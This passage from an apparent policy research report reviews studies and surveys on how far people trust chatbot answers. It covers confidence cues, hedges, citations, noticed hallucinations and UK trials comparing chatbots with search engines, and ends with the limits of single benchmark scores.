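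Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one conversation, in which a chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated an acceleration or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong. One gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg, and another recommended watering the plant every day. Many participants also saw a label, percentage or sentence that expressed high or low confidence, whether or not the answer was right.

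| Answers with a confidence cue | Average accuracy rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |

A meaningless confidence cue therefore changed the ratings about as much as the answer's accuracy did, though both effects were small. Participants rated a single screenshot and had nothing at stake, so they had little reason to study the answer or look it up. Someone about to take the drug might be more careful.

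Among participants who had seen a confidence cue, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when they learned the answer was wrong, and rose by about half a point when they learned it was right. Trust fell furthest when the chatbot had expressed high confidence in a wrong answer. Outside the study, however, usually nobody tells readers that an answer is wrong.

Showing a confidence percentage may not solve the problem, because people interpret it differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans, all under 30. Some took confidence to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

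### Hedges and links

Hedges help most when they appear only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges to just those answers. People accepted 34% of the wrong answers with hedges, compared with 59% without, and their acceptance of right answers hardly changed.

But a developer who knew which answers were wrong could correct them. The researchers also tried a more realistic version, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty. This put hedges on 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell by 16 percentage points, and acceptance of right answers overall fell by 18. Neither change was statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit, but the hedges seem to have made people more cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones.

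Links can also mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites one experiment in which access to sources seemed to help people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for a publishers' trade body. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the source it cited, around 25% when they felt neutral about it, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. Publishers have an interest in this finding, but if it is right, people are far more likely to believe a false claim when a chatbot attributes it to a respected publication, as Meta AI did with Le Point.

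### How much people trust chatbots

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Each person rated six sources of information on two of six topics. The table shows the share who trusted each source at least somewhat on two of the topics closest to Full Fact's.

| Source | Elections | Public services |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 87% | 88% |
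| Online search | 79% | 90% |
| Friends and family | 80% | 87% |
| Chatbots | 63% | 71% |
| Newspapers and television | 56% | 57% |
| Social media | 27% | 32% |

YouGov found much less trust. Only 14% of Britons scored their trust in chatbots as a source of factual information at 6 or more out of 10, about the same as for tabloid newspapers. Part of the gap probably comes from the scales, since trusting something "somewhat" is a lower bar than scoring it 6 out of 10. The samples also differed: Enock and Margetts recruited people through an online research platform, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, while 38% of YouGov's respondents never used AI for leisure, work or study. Among YouGov's respondents who used AI daily for fact-finding, 43% gave chatbots 6 or more.

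Neither survey can show whether this trust is warranted, because neither compares it with how often the answers were right.

### The errors people notice

YouGov also asked Britons who use AI for fact-finding how often they come across hallucinations. Of these users, 23% said very or fairly often, 33% said infrequently or rarely, and 17% said they had never noticed any. Among daily users, 33% said often and 11% said never. YouGov's article doesn't give the survey's date or sample size.

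In May 2025, Warren and colleagues asked a similar question in a survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. About four in five had received a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. These people could check answers online, but the experiments suggest that many would overrate their ability to spot an error by reading alone.

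People can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 20 factual questions a month, a tenth of the answers are wrong, and she notices a quarter of the errors. On average she receives two wrong answers a month, but in about 60% of months she notices none (0.975²⁰). After such a month, she could honestly tell a pollster that she hadn't noticed an error in the past month.

Daily users may notice more errors because they see more answers, because they are better at spotting mistakes, or both. The survey data can't show which, but people who noticed more errors tended to trust chatbots less. Among people who used AI for fact-finding, 21% of those who often encountered hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never did. An outdated figure for a council charge is hard to notice, so it may do little to reduce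 trust.

### The AI Security Institute's trials

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether chatbots leave people misinformed, and their results are reassuring. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine.

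Participants first rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. For comparison, the other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search engine users. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10 points respectively. The researchers concluded that the two methods worked about equally well. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes over both topics, compared with 20 for search engine users.

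In separate trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to flatter users' existing views or to argue for one side. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. But the researchers told GPT-4o to use only true information when arguing for a side, so those conversations can't show what happens when a chatbot argues for something false.

These results are strong evidence against the fear that using chatbots generally spreads political misinformation. If the chatbots had routinely made convincing false claims on these topics, agreement with false statements should have risen, but it fell. The chatbots mostly lacked web search, so newer ones may do better. The trial also compared chatbots with ordinary searching, which many tests of chatbots don't do.

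The evidence that chatbots and search engines taught people equally well is less precise than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in favour of chatbots, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Research had an average effect of 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could plausibly have taught people anywhere from about a third less to half more than search engines did.

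Some of the statements were also poor tests of knowledge. The researchers counted "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, but that is roughly the renewable share of electricity. The share of all energy, including petrol and heating gas, is much lower. A participant who learned this from a chatbot would have appeared less informed. The flaw affected the search group too, so it doesn't obviously favour either group.

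The trial can't show how many wrong answers participants received or believed, because the researchers measured what people believed afterwards and didn't check the accuracy of what the chatbots had told them. ChatGPT-4o made many errors in the Reuters Institute's test during the 2024 election, which suggests that a chatbot can be wrong fairly often and still leave people better informed on average. The trial also covered long-running public debates rather than practical questions such as which ID to take to a polling station.

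The institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after that election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% found the answers accurate. This is another reason for caution, because these users, like those YouGov surveyed, could count only the mistakes they had noticed.

### What a single score can tell a user

A league table gives readers some of the information they can't get from an answer's text, since a chatbot that does much better than its rivals on a good test is probably a better first choice. But reliability varies by question, and a single score doesn't show this. The example below compares two invented chatbots on a test of 60 questions.

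| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that haven't changed recently | 49 of 50 right | 42 of 50 right |
| Rules that changed this year | 5 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |
| Overall score | 90% | 85% |

Chatbot A would top the table, but B would be the better choice for someone asking about a benefit that changed in April. A's high score could encourage people to trust it on the questions where it is weakest. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on how people generalise from one kind of question to another. We might expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too, and people form beliefs about language models in a similar way.

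A score also doesn't show how answers vary by day, so users of two chatbots with the same score may need different advice. One chatbot might score 90% because it always gets the same nine questions in ten right and the tenth wrong, in which case asking again is useless. Another might have a 90% chance of being right on every question each time someone asks. If its errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer would give the right answer about 97% of the time.

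Rankings also go out of date. Computer Weekly reported that Elena Simperl of the ODI warned governments against long contracts because models outperform one another only temporarily.

Even a current, accurate score is more useful for choosing a chatbot than for deciding whether to believe a particular answer, because models with good averages in the ODI's test were still erratic. A voter who picks the top-ranked chatbot is more likely to get a correct answer, but she should still check the ID rules on the official page before going to vote.
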